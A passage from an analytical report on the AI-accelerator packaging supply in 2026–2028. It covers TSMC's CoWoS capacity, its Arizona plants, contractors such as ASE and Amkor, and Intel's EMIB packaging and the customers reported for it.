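A generous estimate for 2028 assumes that Amkor and TSMC both begin volume production in the middle of the year and expand as fast as TSMC's AP8 plant in Tainan. According to press reports, AP8 was expected to reach 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month in roughly its first year, so each Arizona plant would reach about 20,000 a month after six months. Together they would process around 120,000 wafers in 2028, about 5% of TSMC's annual capacity at the rate implied for 2027. TSMC's capacity will probably have grown by then, so the share would be smaller.

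Even those 120,000 wafers might not lead to many more accelerators. Much of the work would be on Arizona-made dies that TSMC would otherwise have packaged in Taiwan. Packaging them in Arizona would free capacity in Taiwan, but some of that capacity would go unused if N3 wafers or memory were the tighter limit in 2028.

If machines are scarce, as Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, suggested in October 2026, a die-placing machine sent to Phoenix may be one that a Taiwanese plant has to wait for. If the main shortage is floor space, the American plants add to total capacity. Nvidia's prepayment makes such an addition more likely at Amkor, because it helps pay for capacity that the contractor might not have risked building with its own money. The GlobalFoundries contract also uses a site where TSMC doesn't have to build anything.

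TSMC could increase supply more cheaply elsewhere if that were its only aim. In July it forecast that new overseas fabs would reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early stages and 3 to 4 later. At its expected 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, the early-stage reduction equals $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion a year. That covers Japan and Germany as well as Arizona, and most of it comes from wafer fabs, but packaging plants in Arizona face the same high American building costs. Until 2029, the extra expense mainly gives TSMC and its customers a second place to package chips. A larger effect on world supply would have to come from Amkor's second phase and TSMC's later plants, and most of those have yet to begin construction.

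## Packaging by other companies: contractors and Intel

Outside companies already do part of TSMC's CoWoS work in Taiwan, and its agreements with Amkor and GlobalFoundries extend this arrangement to America. Intel, by contrast, sells a rival process, EMIB, directly to chip designers. The contractors and Intel could add to the supply of AI accelerators, but they need many of the same parts and machines as TSMC.

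### How companies can divide CoWoS

CoWoS consists of making the interposer, attaching the chips to it, and mounting the finished module on a substrate. A different company can do each step, and companies divided such work before the AI boom. For AMD's Fiji graphics processor of 2015, one of the first products with HBM, TSMC made the processor die, SK hynix made the memory, and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC made the interposer. The contractor ASE assembled the package.

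The last job, mounting the finished module on a substrate, is the easiest to outsource. The solder bumps under the module are much farther apart than microbumps, and contractors have mounted chips this way for decades. But the module is worth far more than the mounting work, so mistakes are expensive. The processor dies and memory in a B200 cost about $3,800, so a contractor that ruins 1% of modules destroys an average of about $38 of parts per package.

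Attaching the chips requires more precise placement, and the contractor also has to thin the wafer with the expensive chips already on it. TSMC still does most of this work itself. If attaching chips is the bottleneck, outsourcing only the last step adds little capacity, although it frees floor space and staff at TSMC.

### ASE, SPIL and the interposer makers

ASE is the world's largest packaging contractor, and SPIL is its subsidiary. Their work for TSMC is mainly mounting modules on substrates and testing the results. ASE also sells its own process, FOCoS, which puts a layer of polymer and copper wiring under the chips, much like CoWoS-R. A designer can therefore buy a complete package from ASE without using CoWoS.

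In February 2026 ASE forecast that its revenue from leading-edge packaging and testing would double that year to $3.2 billion. That is about a seventh of what TSMC's packaging business will probably bring in, and it includes testing and work for other customers. SPIL's former display factories will add space later. If SPIL converts the factory it bought in January 2026 as fast as TSMC converted AP8, production there would start around mid-2027. The contractors were still expanding in July, according to the headline of *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

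TSMC also buys silicon interposers from Vanguard and plans to continue after selling some of its shares in the company. In its May 2026 statement on the sale, TSMC said it had held no seat on Vanguard's board since June 2024, so the work depends more on a contract than on TSMC's control of Vanguard. The statement doesn't specify the volume or the fab. Vanguard's existing fabs use 8-inch wafers, which are poorly suited to large interposers, but its first 12-inch fab, a joint venture in Singapore with the Dutch chipmaker NXP, was due to start production in 2027.

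UMC's role is less clear. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Taiwanese news story, names UMC and Amkor as companies that receive overflow CoWoS work. UMC makes wafers and has experience with interposers, so it probably supplies interposers and leaves assembly to contractors. Full silicon interposers from UMC, like those from GlobalFoundries, would not suit Nvidia's newest accelerators.

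### EMIB step by step

EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) replaces the interposer with small pieces of silicon, placed inside the substrate only where two chips need dense wiring between them.

Intel first makes the bridges by building several layers of fine copper wiring, without transistors, on an ordinary silicon wafer and cutting the wafer into small pieces. The substrate is a stiff core with alternating layers of copper and insulating film on both sides. One machine cuts shallow cavities near the top of the substrate where the edges of neighbouring chips will meet, and another glues a bridge into each cavity. Another layer of film covers the bridges. Lasers drill tiny holes through it to the bridges' contacts, and plating fills the holes with copper.

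The chips then go straight onto the substrate. Each has closely spaced bumps above the bridges, about 45 micrometres apart, and wider ones elsewhere for power and slower signals. A die designed for CoWoS usually has microbumps across its whole surface, so its designer has to change the bump layout before Intel can package it. This is one reason customers can't move a finished product to EMIB when CoWoS capacity runs short.

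In the original EMIB, power has to go around a bridge rather than up through it. EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias to the bridge, which improve power delivery and signal quality, according to Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site. The change matters most for HBM, because the memory's densest connections sit directly above the bridges.

EMIB uses much less silicon than CoWoS-S. For example, 20 bridges of 5 by 8 millimetres would cover 800 square millimetres, about a tenth of the area of a nine-reticle interposer, and one 12-inch wafer would supply enough bridges for about 80 such packages. CoWoS-L also uses small bridges, but TSMC builds the interposer around them on a round wafer, which holds only four or five packages of 9.5 reticles. Substrate makers work on rectangular panels, typically about 510 by 515 millimetres, which hold sixteen substrates of 120 by 120 millimetres each.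 Intel therefore already has much of the geometric advantage that TSMC hopes to get from CoPoS.

### The limits of EMIB

Bridges provide dense wiring only between neighbouring chips. A signal to a chip farther away has to use the substrate's coarser wires or pass through the chips in between. A silicon interposer can run fine wires anywhere on its surface, which gives the designer more freedom.

Heat causes a second problem. In EMIB, the finest joints touch the substrate, whereas in CoWoS an interposer separates them from it. When a 33-millimetre die and the substrate below it cool by 200 degrees Celsius, the substrate shrinks by about 80 micrometres more than the die. Without correction, each end of the die would be about 40 micrometres out of place, almost the distance between two neighbouring fine bumps. Manufacturers reduce the mismatch by heating the die more than the substrate and by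 adjusting the positions of the contacts in advance. But the substrate can still warp, and larger substrates warp more.

Yield may be the biggest uncertainty. In May, TrendForce's *Intel’s EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026) relayed a report that EMIB yields had reached 90%. If EMIB were used to package the B200's parts, that yield would waste about $420 for every good package, compared with less than $80 at TSMC's 98%. The difference is about 5% of the B200's production cost, which a customer without enough CoWoS capacity could easily accept. The comparison is rough because the reported 90% may be for simpler packages than AI accelerators.

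Intel has long experience with EMIB in its own products. Its Clearwater Forest server processor has 17 dies and 12 bridges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028*. According to the headline of Schilling's *Hot Chips 2026*, Intel is turning away from EMIB for its own processors but has high hopes for it as a service to other companies. If that is right, Intel's experience with EMIB may soon grow more slowly. Intel could give outside customers more of its existing lines, but it would also depend on those customers to fill them.

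Intel's designs are already larger than anything TSMC mass-produces. *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that at a packaging conference in 2026 Intel showed EMIB-T designs of more than ten reticles with HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. On 4 December Intel said it had begun making the first batches of a package of about 120 by 120 millimetres, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). Intel describes it as a nine-reticle package, and nine reticles cover about 7,700 square millimetres, or just over half of the substrate.

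TSMC plans its 9.5-reticle package for 2027, so Intel could reach that size before TSMC with its initial batches. But GeekRadar points out that Intel still has to show it can assemble the package in large numbers.

### One public customer and many reported ones

In November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). The agreement came with a long-term deal for Intel's Xeon server processors. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as an expansion of Intel's work with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The same month, Intel announced an unnamed first outside customer for its 18A chip process. That customer ordered chips, so the announcement is not evidence of another packaging order.

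Google is the most important reported customer. It has chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for Humufish, a future generation of its TPU accelerators, according to *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026). In June, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Google had booked packaging for more than three million TPUs in 2028.

Reports disagree on which Google chip would use Intel's EMIB packaging. Mujtaba names the TPUv8e in *Google Is Reportedly A Major Intel Foundry Customer*, while TrendForce names the TPU v9, due in 2027. Google may plan to use EMIB for more than one chip, or some reports may have the wrong name. The collaboration that Intel and Google announced in April 2026 was on Xeon processors and custom infrastructure chips, which take over networking and storage work in servers.

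| Company | EMIB plans | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Agreement to use EMIB | Public commitment |
| Google | TPUs for 2027 or 2028, more than three million in one report | Several press reports |
| Amazon | Packaging for its own AI chips | Press reports of talks |
| Meta | Possible use in its MTIA accelerators | Press reports of interest |
| MediaTek | Hiring engineers with EMIB experience | One newspaper report |
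| Nvidia | Possible use in the Feynman generation | Press reports only |

The Amazon entry comes from an April WIRED article, which cited multiple sources on Intel's talks with both Google and Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly in talks with Google and Amazon over advanced packaging* relayed the report. Talks can fail, and a chip designer can use them to get better terms from TSMC.

Statements by David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, support the idea that large orders were close. He had once expected packaging to bring in a few hundred million dollars. By the first-quarter call he expected more than $1 billion, according to DIGITIMES, and in March he said Intel was close to deals worth billions of dollars a year. Wccftech's *Intel's advanced packaging is getting the attention it needs from AI customers* reported that he also said customers were willing to "prepay" for capacity.

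The reported Google order is large enough to fit those figures. At the B200's packaging cost of about $1,100, three million packages would bring in $3.3 billion. But in the first quarter of 2026, Intel's foundry division earned only $174 million of its $5.4 billion in revenue from outside customers.

### What Wei said about Intel

In April Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley told Wei that some customers were considering EMIB because it suited larger packages. He asked whether TSMC would let a competitor such as Intel package processor dies that TSMC makes. Wei did not say yes or no, according to TSMC. He called the competitors' technology "very attractive", said more choice for customers could bring TSMC more business, and added, "we don't leave any business on the table".

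In July, Wei welcomed packaging by rivals. Haas Liu of Bank of America then asked whether Intel could use packaging as a way into the wafer business, according to the transcript from TSMC (2026). Wei replied that packaging and wafers were "two different things", and that if they weren't, ASE would also be a competitor in wafers. ASE is a weak comparison because it doesn't make processor wafers, while Intel does and wants to sell more of them. A customer that trusts Intel with its packages may find it easier to try Intel's 18A process next.

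Wei's welcome of packaging by other companies makes financial sense only while CoWoS is full. Once TSMC has spare capacity, it has good reason to want back the customers who package their chips elsewhere, because it loses that packaging revenue. By Epoch AI's estimates, packaging a B200 brings in more revenue than making its two processor dies.

In July, Arthur Lai of Macquarie asked how TSMC would respond if EMIB-T ran into problems, and Wei said it would do whatever it could to help its customers. When an analyst raised the same possibility in October, Wei again made no specific promise but said getting customers' products to market was TSMC's first priority, 张 reported. A chip designer can't count on this as a backup, because moving a chip from EMIB back to CoWoS would take a new bump layout and a free place on TSMC's lines.

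### Full lines or better technology?

Many reports assume that designers turn to Intel because TSMC is full, and the timing supports this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T heads for fab rollout this year*, TrendForce reported in December 2025 that CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L were fully booked and that Google had cut its 2026 TPU target by a million because it couldn't get enough capacity. Reports of Google's talks with Intel multiplied over the following months. Customers' willingness to pay in advance also suggests that they worry about supply.

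The list of reported EMIB customers also suggests that companies are turning to it because CoWoS capacity is scarce, rather than because EMIB is better. Nvidia is the largest buyer of CoWoS and has the strongest claim on new capacity. Most of the reported EMIB customers are cloud companies that compete with Nvidia for what remains. If EMIB were better, Nvidia would probably be among the first to adopt it, but its reported link to EMIB is for Feynman, a later chip generation.

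Chan gave a technical explanation, which was that EMIB avoids the need for ever larger interposers. The reported orders also fit this explanation, because they are for chips due in 2027 and 2028, when many packages will be larger. An order for 2028 can't replace the TPUs that Google reportedly gave up in 2026, but Google could still have placed it because of the capacity shortage if it expected the shortage to last until 2028, as Wei does.

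Both motives probably matter. The shortage gave designers a reason to spend time and money on a second process, and EMIB's suitability for large packages made it worth considering for future chips. Some may also want packaging in the United States or a stronger position in price talks with TSMC. Their motives will be clearer when CoWoS capacity is easier to get. Designers that came to Intel only for capacity could then return to TSMC for their next generation of chips, while those that prefer EMIB would stay.

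Samsung could also benefit from the shortage. TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) mentions market speculation that Samsung and Intel would receive overflow demand, but this is weaker evidence than even the reported EMIB orders.

### The shortages rivals share

Intel's lines add packaging capacity that TSMC doesn't have to build. If Google's three million TPUs had interposers of 3.5 to 5.5 reticles, packaging them at TSMC would take 18,000 to 36,000 CoWoS wafers a month. TSMC plans to reach 260,000 a month by 2028, according to AsiaAI.FYI, so packaging the TPUs at Intel would free 7% to 14% of that capacity. That would help other customers noticeably, but TSMC's own expansion from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 would add several times as much.

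A package from Intel still needs HBM and processor dies, and most of these customers get the dies from TSMC. Intel has validated memory from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron for its 120-millimetre package, which lets a customer use whichever supplier has stock but doesn't increase the total supply. A low packaging yield would make the memory shortage worse, because at a 90% yield each good package uses about 9% more HBM than at 98%.

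EMIB may need more from substrate makers than CoWoS does. A 120-millimetre square substrate has 2.7 times the area of the one in the CoWoS-L test package that TSMC's engineers described in 2023, and EMIB adds cavities and bridges to it. Part of the increase comes from package size, since large CoWoS packages also need large substrates. The insulating film between the copper layers, known as ABF, comes almost entirely from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Wccftech described the supply in a headline as "running dangerously low". If film or finished substrates run short, Intel, TSMC and ASE will compete for them.

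Machines are another shared constraint. According to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), packaging tools ordered in July would take at least seven to nine months to arrive. A contractor that ordered then would receive its machines between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and would still have to install and qualify them. Equipment makers were waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders, and some feared the delay would make deliveries late. TSMC's large orders could also push smaller buyers further back in the queue.

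Intel is less exposed to this than ASE or SPIL because it already has EMIB lines, and some of its steps, such as embedding bridges, use different equipment from CoWoS. It still needs machines to place the chips and scarce test machines to check them.

Other companies can relieve a shortage of packaging, but not a shortage of N3 wafers or HBM. In 2026 most of the help came from contractors doing part of TSMC's work. Intel's larger contribution depends on products due in 2027 and 2028, and on whether it can assemble very large packages in volume at acceptable yields.
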